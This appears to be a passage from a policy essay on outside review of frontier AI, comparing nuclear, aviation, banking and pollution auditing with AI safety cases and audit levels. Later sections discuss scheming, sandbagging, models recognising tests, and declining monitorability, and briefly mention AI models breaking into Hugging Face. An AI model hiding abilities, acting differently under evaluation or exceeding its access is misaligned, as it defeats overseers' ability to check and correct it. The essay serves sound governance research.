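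These reasons fail when the harm crosses a border. Suppose releasing Tern's model would be worth $100 million, all of it to Averna, and would carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak costing the world $500 billion. The expected loss is $500 million. If Averna would suffer 4 per cent of that, or $20 million, a regulator that counted only its own citizens would clear the model. Even an honest, expert and careful regulator could therefore approve a release whose expected cost to the world is five times its benefit. If customers abroad gained another $400 million, the release would break even for the world.

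Bias makes this worse. Tern's importance to Averna's economy may lead the regulator to read a doubtful trial generously, and Tern, which supplied the trial, has an even stronger interest in the result. If the regulator defers to Tern and a reviewer then defers to the regulator, the reviewer may end up relying on Tern's own opinion of its model. Deference at each stage should therefore rest on some check that was not made at the stage before.

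| Question in the Averna case | How much a reviewer should defer |
| --- | --- |
| How much risk Averna's people should accept for their own benefit | A great deal, because they can vote on it |
| How much risk Belmor's people should bear | Not at all, because they have no vote in Averna |
| Which scientific methods are respectable | A great deal, including to a minority view |
| Whether the trial supports a rating of "Low" | Little, unless the reasoning holds at each step and outsiders can check it |
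| Whether Tern tested the right version | Not at all, because anyone with the records can check |

This does not mean that Belmor should decide instead. Belmor may have an AI company to protect, and the SPS Agreement exists because governments present such interests as safety concerns. Giving every country a veto would also block too many harmless models. If each of 190 governments had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would object to about 98 per cent of such models.

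A neutral reviewer could hold both countries to the Appellate Body's test. Belmor would have to show respectable science and coherent reasoning before its objection counted. Averna would then have to answer that objection with evidence of the same quality, and the reviewer would decide for itself how much risk the people of Belmor should have to bear.

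## What nuclear power, aviation and banking show

Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and large banks all assess the dangers of their own work, and a public authority then reviews the assessment. They have done this for decades, so their record can show whether regulators learn what the companies know. In the two worst cases, at Fukushima and at Boeing, the company had evidence of the danger, and the regulator received it too late or not at all.

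Nuclear power, aviation and banking all require outside approval, whereas California's AI law lets a company go ahead purely on its own judgement. A nuclear power station needs a licence, an airliner needs a certificate, and a bank needs permission to use its own risk model.

### The nuclear operator's prime responsibility

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards that many national nuclear rules draw on. The first of the ten principles in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives "prime responsibility for safety" to whoever runs a facility that creates radiation risks. For a power station, this is the *licensee*, the company that holds the licence. The licensee keeps this responsibility for the plant's whole life and cannot transfer it to a designer or contractor. A company that ran a plant without a licence would have the same responsibility.

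The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, turns this principle into a duty. Under Article 9, each member state must make sure that the licence holder has prime responsibility and meets it. Article 7 requires states to inspect plants, ban anyone from running one without a licence, and have the power to suspend or revoke licences. Article 8 requires a regulator that has enough authority, staff and money and is effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

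Under the IAEA's principles, the operator of a nuclear plant has prime responsibility for safety, but it may build and start the plant only after satisfying the regulator that its safety measures are adequate. It has to satisfy the regulator again when conditions change. In the terms used for AI, nuclear power is therefore regulator-first, even though the operator writes the safety case.

Nuclear law requires operators to get a licence but still holds them fully responsible if something goes wrong. If a plant's engineers find a cracked pipe the morning after an inspection, they have to deal with it, whatever the inspector wrote. This weakens one argument for letting AI developers judge first, that a company deciding alone cannot use government approval as an excuse.

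The IAEA's principles require benefits to be weighed against risks, as the FRONTIER Act would, but they also set a fixed limit on the risk any individual may face, however large the benefits. A facility's benefits must outweigh its radiation risks, and governments often make that judgement at the highest level, for example when they decide whether to have nuclear power.

Close supervision is easier when there are few companies to supervise. The UK government's ninth national report under the convention listed fifteen reactors and a twin-reactor site under construction, and two companies held the licences for all of them. A regulator can get to know two companies well, and could probably do the same with the five or so frontier AI developers.

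### What peer review missed before Fukushima

Under the convention, governments also review each other. Each member reports on how it is meeting its duties, the others read the report and may ask for clarification, and they all meet at least every three years. The reviews do not include plant inspections, and the convention sets no penalties. Its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention", meaning that it relies on encouragement and on governments' wish to look competent to their peers.

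The members had held four of these meetings, with Japan taking part, when a tsunami about fourteen metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi power station on 11 March 2011. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for waves of about six metres. The water cut off the electricity needed for cooling, three reactor cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. TEPCO was legally responsible, but the Japanese state had to advance much of the compensation.

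In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site might reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked outside engineers to study the question further instead of building higher defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which is hard to reconcile with Article 8.

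Foreign reviewers had noticed part of the problem with the regulator. In 2007 an IAEA team of foreign regulators, sent separately from the convention's meetings, advised Japan to clarify how the agency shared its work with a second safety body, but considered the agency effectively independent of the ministry's energy-policy arm. After the accident, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the regulator and TEPCO had colluded, and called the disaster man-made. Japan created a separate regulator in 2012.

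The convention's meetings missed the tsunami risk because a national report describes a country's laws, institutions and programmes for all its plants, and would not include a wave calculation for one stretch of coast. The convention keeps the debates at its review meetings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how hard the other members pressed Japan. A deeper review would have helped only if it had reached TEPCO's own calculations, which the national regulator had not seen either.

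After the accident, Switzerland proposed making stricter design rules binding, but in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration. A similar system for AI, in which governments reported on their own regulators, could expose a regulator that lacked staff or independence, but it would be unlikely to find a dangerous model.

The convention does give neighbouring countries one useful right. Under Article 17, a state planning a new plant must consult nearby members that the plant might affect and, if they ask, give them the information they need to assess the danger to their territory. In the invented dispute over Tern's model, a similar rule would have let Belmor's scientists examine the evidence before the release. Such a rule is harder to apply to AI because a model on the internet could affect every country, not just a few neighbours.

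### How Boeing's MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before American airlines can fly it. But it lacks the staff to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), most of the world's aviation authorities delegate work in some form. The review team, formed after two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX, consisted of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities.

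The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. The second, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killed 157. On both flights a faulty sensor reading set off software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

Boeing had designed MCAS for a narrow purpose. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose went down. Its power then grew during development:

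1. At first MCAS worked only in tight turns at high speed, and it could turn the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.
2. In flight tests, the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.
3. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.
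4. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version.

The FAA therefore had a safety assessment of a less powerful system than the one Boeing planned to sell. Tern's trial had the same flaw because it tested an older version.

Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within one second and respond within another three. MCAS turned the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move slightly more than one degree, which a pilot should be able to counter. Under the new 2.5-degree limit, a full movement took about nine seconds, and a crew that reacted slowly would face all of it.

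The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected trouble. One of Boeing's own test pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to.

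Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had taken it out of the draft manual. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times as the crew fought it.

### Why the FAA missed it

The FAA's staff had heard of MCAS, but only in pieces, spread over several documents and among groups that did not talk to each other. Boeing submitted its hazard analysis shortly before the official flight tests, too late for the FAA to influence the design. The FAA got only a summary, and the assumptions about pilots stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

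The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. At the start it let Boeing's authorised employees approve about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, and it handed over more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated those too. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

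In 2016 one of Boeing's authorised employees raised concerns inside the company about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, two faults that later contributed to both crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that nobody passed these concerns to the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, authorised employees were to try to settle questions internally before taking them to the FAA's experts, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on them.

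The House committee documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts. In a draft internal survey, 49 per cent of the FAA employees who responded believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much to industry.

The House report, written by staff of the committee's Democratic majority, is harsher in tone than the international team's account, but the two agree that information was scattered and oversight was weak. The international team did not object to delegation itself, but thought that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is a guess by a group consisting largely of regulators, but it is plausible because the faults were easy to recognise once people looked at the whole system. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, its first two safety issues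 were the single sensor and the repeated commands.

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but left the aircraft in service, although its own analysis suggested about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. They could act because each controls its own airspace, much as Belmor could ban Tern's model at home.

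Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. Aviation's longer safety record is much better. Christopher Hart, who led the international team, noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that the United States had seen one passenger death in more than ten years. Delegation seems to work well when a company's engineers check familiar parts against well-tested rules, but it worked badly when Boeing used the stabiliser in a way the rules had never covered. Most of what a frontier AI developer needs to check is closer to the stabiliser case.

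### The 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and assign them FAA safety advisers, and a manufacturer that interferes with their work can be fined. The FAA may no longer delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how people will behave.

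The act kept delegation, which was realistic given the difference in staff numbers. The act's results are mixed. In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the plane had left Boeing's factory without four bolts. This was a manufacturing fault, whereas the act deals mainly with design approval. But the following month an expert group created by the act reported that Boeing managers still had ways to retaliate against authorised employees, for example through decisions about those employees' pay.

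Parts of this reform would suit AI better than aircraft certification as a whole does, because they don't require an accurate way to measure a model's danger. A law could require a developer to tell its outside reviewer whenever it changed a model after testing it, and could let the company's testers speak to the reviewer without going through their managers.

### Banks that model their own risk

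A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called *capital*, so that losses fall on the owners first. Riskier loans require more capital. Regulators calculate the amount from *risk-weighted assets*. If a bank lends €100 million at a risk weight of 50 per cent, the loans count as €50 million of risk-weighted assets. With a capital requirement of 10 per cent, the bank needs €5 million of capital. If the risk weight were 30 per cent, it would need €3 million.

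International rules let banks estimate these risks with their own *internal models*, once a supervisor has approved them. A typical model estimates the chance that a borrower will default and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. Banks know their borrowers better than a supervisor does, but they also benefit from low estimates, which let them lend more with the same capital.

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, supervisors worried that banks' models produced different results for similar risks. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, began re-examining such models in 2016 and published the results in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021).

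| What the ECB's review involved | Result |
| --- | --- |
| On-site investigations | 200, at 65 banks |
| Findings | More than 5,800, about 30 per cent of them of high severity |
| Supervisory decisions | 253, of which 74 per cent limited the use of a model |
| Risk-weighted assets under the models | Up 12 per cent, or about €275 billion |
| Banks' main capital ratio | Down 0.71 percentage points on average |

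A bank's capital would thus have dropped from 14 per cent of its risk-weighted assets to about 13.3 per cent. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, subject to these corrections. The ECB (2021) said in its press release that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

This does not prove that the banks deliberately chose low estimates. Some findings arose because the rules were unclear or national supervisors understood them differently. The ECB was also looking for models that underestimated capital needs, so its corrections would have raised the total even if every mistake had been honest. A supervisor had approved every model, so the errors count against the earlier reviewers as well as the banks.

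The weakest results concerned loans to large companies and other banks. These borrowers seldom default, so banks had few cases from which to estimate, and some relied on data that did not represent their own loans. In 96 per cent of these investigations, the ECB found at least one serious fault in the estimates of defaults or losses. Where defaults were too rare to measure, regulators took part of the judgement away from banks. The ECB imposed minimum values on some of the models, and the latest international rules no longer let banks model losses for some of these loans.

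If a fault led a bank to hold too little capital, the ECB immediately restricted the model or required a more cautious calculation. It then set a deadline for the lasting repair. For more than 40 per cent of the required actions, the deadline was between twelve and eighteen months. The restriction usually stayed in force until the ECB confirmed that the bank had done the work.

Banking supervisors can also compare banks with one another, because many banks lend to similar customers. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, compares the results of different banks' models every year, which helps it spot a bank whose estimates are unusually low. An AI reviewer could borrow this method by having several developers run the same biological or hacking tests under the same conditions. A developer whose testing method found much less ability than the others' would need to explain the difference.

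### How far the cases carry over to AI

| | What reviewers can measure | How fast the product changes | How well people understand its failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Radiation doses, against legal limits | Plants run for decades | Well, though TEPCO underestimated a known hazard |
| Aviation | Crashes per million flights | The 737 MAX took nearly five years to certify | Well, because independent investigators study each crash |
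| Banking | Defaults and losses, where there are enough of them | Banks often have a year or more to repair a model | Fairly well, except for rare defaults |
| Frontier AI | Scores on tests that can understate a model's abilities | Companies change models within weeks or months | Poorly, since many abilities come to light only after release |

Like a bank whose borrowers have never defaulted, an AI developer has no past cases from which to estimate the risk of catastrophe. A developer that puts the yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million has even less evidence than a bank estimating losses on loans to large companies. A reviewer following the ECB's example would impose cautious assumptions instead of accepting the developer's figure. Poor measurement also weakens the main reason for deferring to developers, which is that they know more than regulators. Boeing and TEPCO had specific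 evidence of danger that their regulators lacked, but an AI developer may not know how dangerous its own model is. A regulator would know no more, however, and an official who had to approve each release, as in nuclear power, would have no established standard for deciding.

The timetables of these older industries are too slow for AI, because a company could release and replace several AI models in the five years that the ECB's review or the certification of the 737 MAX took. The ECB's practice of restricting a bank's model first and then setting a deadline for repairs would still be useful. The European Commission could do something similar with its power to have a company restrict an AI model's availability.

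Nguyen explains in *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI failures are harder to understand because AI systems produce outputs based on probabilities, pursue goals on their own, and learn in ways that nobody can fully trace. Nguyen argues that people have managed each of these features separately, but never all of them together. If an AI system that sorts hospital patients mishandled an unusual case, investigators might establish that it sent the patient to the wrong place but not why. By contrast, investigators could trace the 737 MAX crashes to a faulty sensor and a particular piece of software. Some of Nguyen's precedents, such as Roman carrier pigeons, are too remote to prove much, but the comparison with aviation is a good one.

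Wills also cites aviation and nuclear power, where governments already supervise companies that know more than they do. These are reasonable precedents, but the 737 MAX shows how much supervision depends on staff. The FAA had the legal power to examine MCAS thoroughly but too few experienced engineers to do it. An AI regulator with strong powers and a small technical team could easily end up in the same position.

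Incident reporting would be easier to copy than certification, because it does not require anyone to predict a failure. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew did not learn of it.

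Pilots in the United States can report near misses confidentially, and independent investigators start work within hours of a crash. Nguyen notes that the country has no federal equivalent for AI. Independent researchers run the AI Incident Database, which recorded more than 360 incidents in 2025. Nguyen proposes a voluntary federal register, separate from the agencies that punish companies, with legal protection for those who report. Such protection might bring in more reports than California's compulsory scheme, which offers companies none. It would have to exclude deliberate concealment, or a company in Boeing's position could report a danger in confidence and go on selling the product.

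## Experiments and trials of outside review

Most plans for outside review of AI let the developer choose and pay its reviewer. The best evidence on whether this makes reviewers too lenient comes from an experiment on factories in India. Trials of AI review have so far been small, and they provide more evidence on what outsiders can find than on whether their findings change a decision.

### Who appoints the auditor

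Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would have cost a typical textile plant's auditor about 40,000 to do properly, and some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

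Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, these plants had different rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
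- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

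Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit on particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

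Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore came from the changed incentives, not from better firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The dirtiest plants made nearly all of this reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the regulator mainly punished large violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, and in more than 70 per cent where a plant exceeded it tenfold.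 Honest reports thus reduced pollution where plants expected a penalty. An AI developer that received an honest but unfavourable audit under the White House Accord would face no penalty.

The researchers introduced the experiment's changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Duflo and colleagues also warn that engineers and auditors might begin to collude if the scheme ran for longer.

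Pollution is easier to audit than AI. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, but nobody can measure a model's biological risk as reliably. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would therefore be difficult. A regulator could still assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund, and have another team rerun a random fifth of their tests.

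### Outsiders review a Google DeepMind safety case

Honest reviewers also need to find the weak points in a developer's argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it was as good at stealth as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. This kind of argument avoids the harder task of proving that a model's aims are good.

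Six reviewers with experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They worked from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for dividing a case into claims, arguments and evidence and looking for any doubt that could change the conclusion. Each first read the case alone to avoid influencing the others. They then checked the logic step by step, made their own list of ways a model used inside a company could cause serious damage, weighed the test results, and wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument.

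The reviewers found the scope of DeepMind's safety case unclear. It did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, or whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory that staff might connect to it. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released the model or had published the case only as research.

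The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's central premise that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, and that the same would be true of a model. They cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty code. These are imperfect counterexamples, because both were accidents and Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. But the CrowdStrike case does show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls without stealth.

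DeepMind's test results also supported less than the case claimed. The reviewers judged them moderate evidence that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was doing its best on the tests rather than deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

Finally, the case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but it included no measurable condition that would end it sooner. DeepMind had commercial reasons to add some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on, since a model that understands its situation is a more useful assistant. A three-month review like this one would have ended only about a month before the case expired, even if it had begun the day DeepMind published the case.

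The reviewers recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, define the harm it covers, describe the system and where people will use it, and justify how long the case will remain valid. Developers should show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers under controlled access. Reviewers should analyse the risks themselves before they read the developer's analysis, so that it doesn't bias them.

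The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach that usually finds faults, and they judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to approve a release. They blame the gaps more on the state of the field than on DeepMind. They had no way to measure whether their findings changed any decision. With closer contact with DeepMind, they add, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information. Their most practical result is that many of the main concerns had already come up when the six read the case on their own, and those with more relevant experience spotted more. A few experienced people reading a draft for a week might therefore provide much of the benefit of a full review.

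### Whether the person who decides understands the case

A good safety case does not help much if the executive who approves the release has not understood it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues studied this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They worry that commercial pressure leaves less time for scrutiny, and that AI can now produce well-written safety documents that nobody has thought through.

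One proposal adds two documents. The first explains why the safety argument is coherent, what connects it to the facts, and which of its simplifications are close enough to the truth. The second is a personal statement by the decision-maker, who must show that they can explain the argument, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it, and revise it when new evidence arrives. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether it matters. At the fictional company Tern, whoever signed the "Low" rating would have had to explain how the trial supported it, and might have noticed that the biologists had used an older version of the model.

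The researchers tried the method on two cases. One was a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work alongside people. The other was the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because its uncertainty and stakes are far greater. They were able to apply the method to both, and while applying it they changed the decision, the system and the safety argument in response. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone. The study therefore shows that people can write such documents, but not that the documents lead to better decisions.

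### Levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of questioning a model to years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the audit could support | What it could miss | Possible cost |
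| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | Several versions of the model through a software connection, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents, usually for a few weeks | The tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, unredacted safety cases and staff in several departments, for months | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
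| 3. High | All models, training data and relevant staff, over several years | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and sites visited at short notice, with several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody had foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

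The proposal treats level 1 as the minimum for any frontier developer and calls for the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. It estimated in January 2026 that level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year and level 4 perhaps by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

The review of DeepMind's safety case did not reach level 1, because the reviewers did not test the model. A level 1 audit of Tern would probably also have missed that the company ran its trial on an older version. A level 2 audit would have had a good chance of finding this, because auditors at that level check that the model they examine is the one customers get, and they rerun some of the company's own tests.

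Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, not just one model. A developer runs many models, including experimental versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Outsiders could read an accurate, favourable audit of its best-known chatbot and still learn little about its most dangerous system. An audit limited to public products would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

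The four levels are a proposal, and several of the people behind it work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain work from compulsory audits. Nobody has yet measured how many more faults a level 2 audit catches than a level 1 audit. The scheme would still make vague claims harder to sustain, because a company that said it had "passed an audit" would have to state the level.

### What limits the reviewers

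Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to outside audits. A yearly audit at $1 million would cost $3 million over three years, or 0.3 per cent of the $1 billion in AI spending that would trigger the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement.

Giving outside auditors access is hard because a model's weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, and privacy law or export controls may prevent an auditor from seeing some material. One answer is a secure computing environment in which the auditor can test the model without copying it and the company cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software of this kind, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can already do.

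The DeepMind review took six people about four person-months in total, or about three weeks if all six had worked full time. At that rate, if five frontier developers each produced four safety cases a year, reviewing all twenty would take roughly seven full-time staff. That estimate covers only one round of comments on published documents and leaves out model testing and time for the developer's replies. Testing for biological risk or hacking needs specialists whom the developers and the EU's AI Office also want to hire.

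In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day. The engineers guarded against this by visiting unannounced. Reviewers of AI models can't easily surprise them, because a model may recognise a test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

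AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves reviewers less to read.

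When a model suspects it is being tested, reassuring results become less reliable than alarming ones, even though the model may not behave differently. A model that completes a dangerous task can clearly do it, but one that fails may have held back. The problem is worst for arguments like DeepMind's, which depend on what a model cannot do, and for level 1 audits, in which the auditor can do little more than question the model and read its answers. More realistic tests should help, but reviewers will also need evidence from outside the test, such as the model's internal workings, records of its behavior in ordinary use, and investigations after something has gone wrong, like METR's after the July 2026 break-in.

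### Should developers choose their own auditors?

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the FRONTIER Act and similar plans, including a pilot that Connecticut enacted in spring 2026, because developers would typically select and pay the private bodies that certify them. Supporters reply that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. Some would also reward companies for taking part. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposal by Dean Ball that would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

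Pollution auditors in Gujarat competed for business, and plants rewarded the ones who were cheap and lenient, which is a reason to doubt that competition keeps auditors honest. A well-known AI auditor would have more reputation to lose than a small pollution-testing firm. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more where there are only a few auditors, and they found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that recent American failures in corporate auditing and credit rating suggest that reputation is not enough without oversight.

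Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year, and far fewer are able to examine a frontier model. An auditor also needs months to understand a developer's systems, so an assignment could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex clients. Even with only three or four auditors, assignment would mean that no developer could dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. Brundage and colleagues require payment from someone other than the company only at level 3 and above. The Gujarat results are a good reason to start at a lower level, since auditors paid by the plants were unreliable even on simple measurements.

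AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has to pay claims out of its own capital, so it loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk, whereas an auditor has usually collected its fee long before any accident. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money whenever a fire does not spread, so it has a stronger reason than any one homeowner to pay for prevention.

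Outside review by insurers depends on their knowing what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls their lack of information the most fundamental failure in the market. Insurers cannot see which models a client uses or whether its safeguards exist, so they cannot tell careful clients from careless ones or notice when a client takes more risks because it is insured. Insurance against hacking took about twenty years to mature and never developed a good way to check clients' defences. An insurer of frontier AI would have to send in auditors, who would face the same difficulties as other reviewers with access, staff and models that recognise tests.

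Many insurers do not want to cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and that another insurer, Mosaic, considered the technology too much of a "black box".

Catastrophes are the hardest harms to insure. Insurers have no past cases to base a price on, and every policy has a maximum payout. If a policy paid up to $5 billion and an outbreak cost $500 billion, the premium would reflect only 1 per cent of the harm. In the earlier worked example, a developer that bore 1 per cent of the harm still profited from releasing models that its own test had flagged as unsafe. Private insurance is better suited to smaller, more frequent losses, such as those from faulty code or leaked data, where insurers would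 soon learn from claims which developers were careless.

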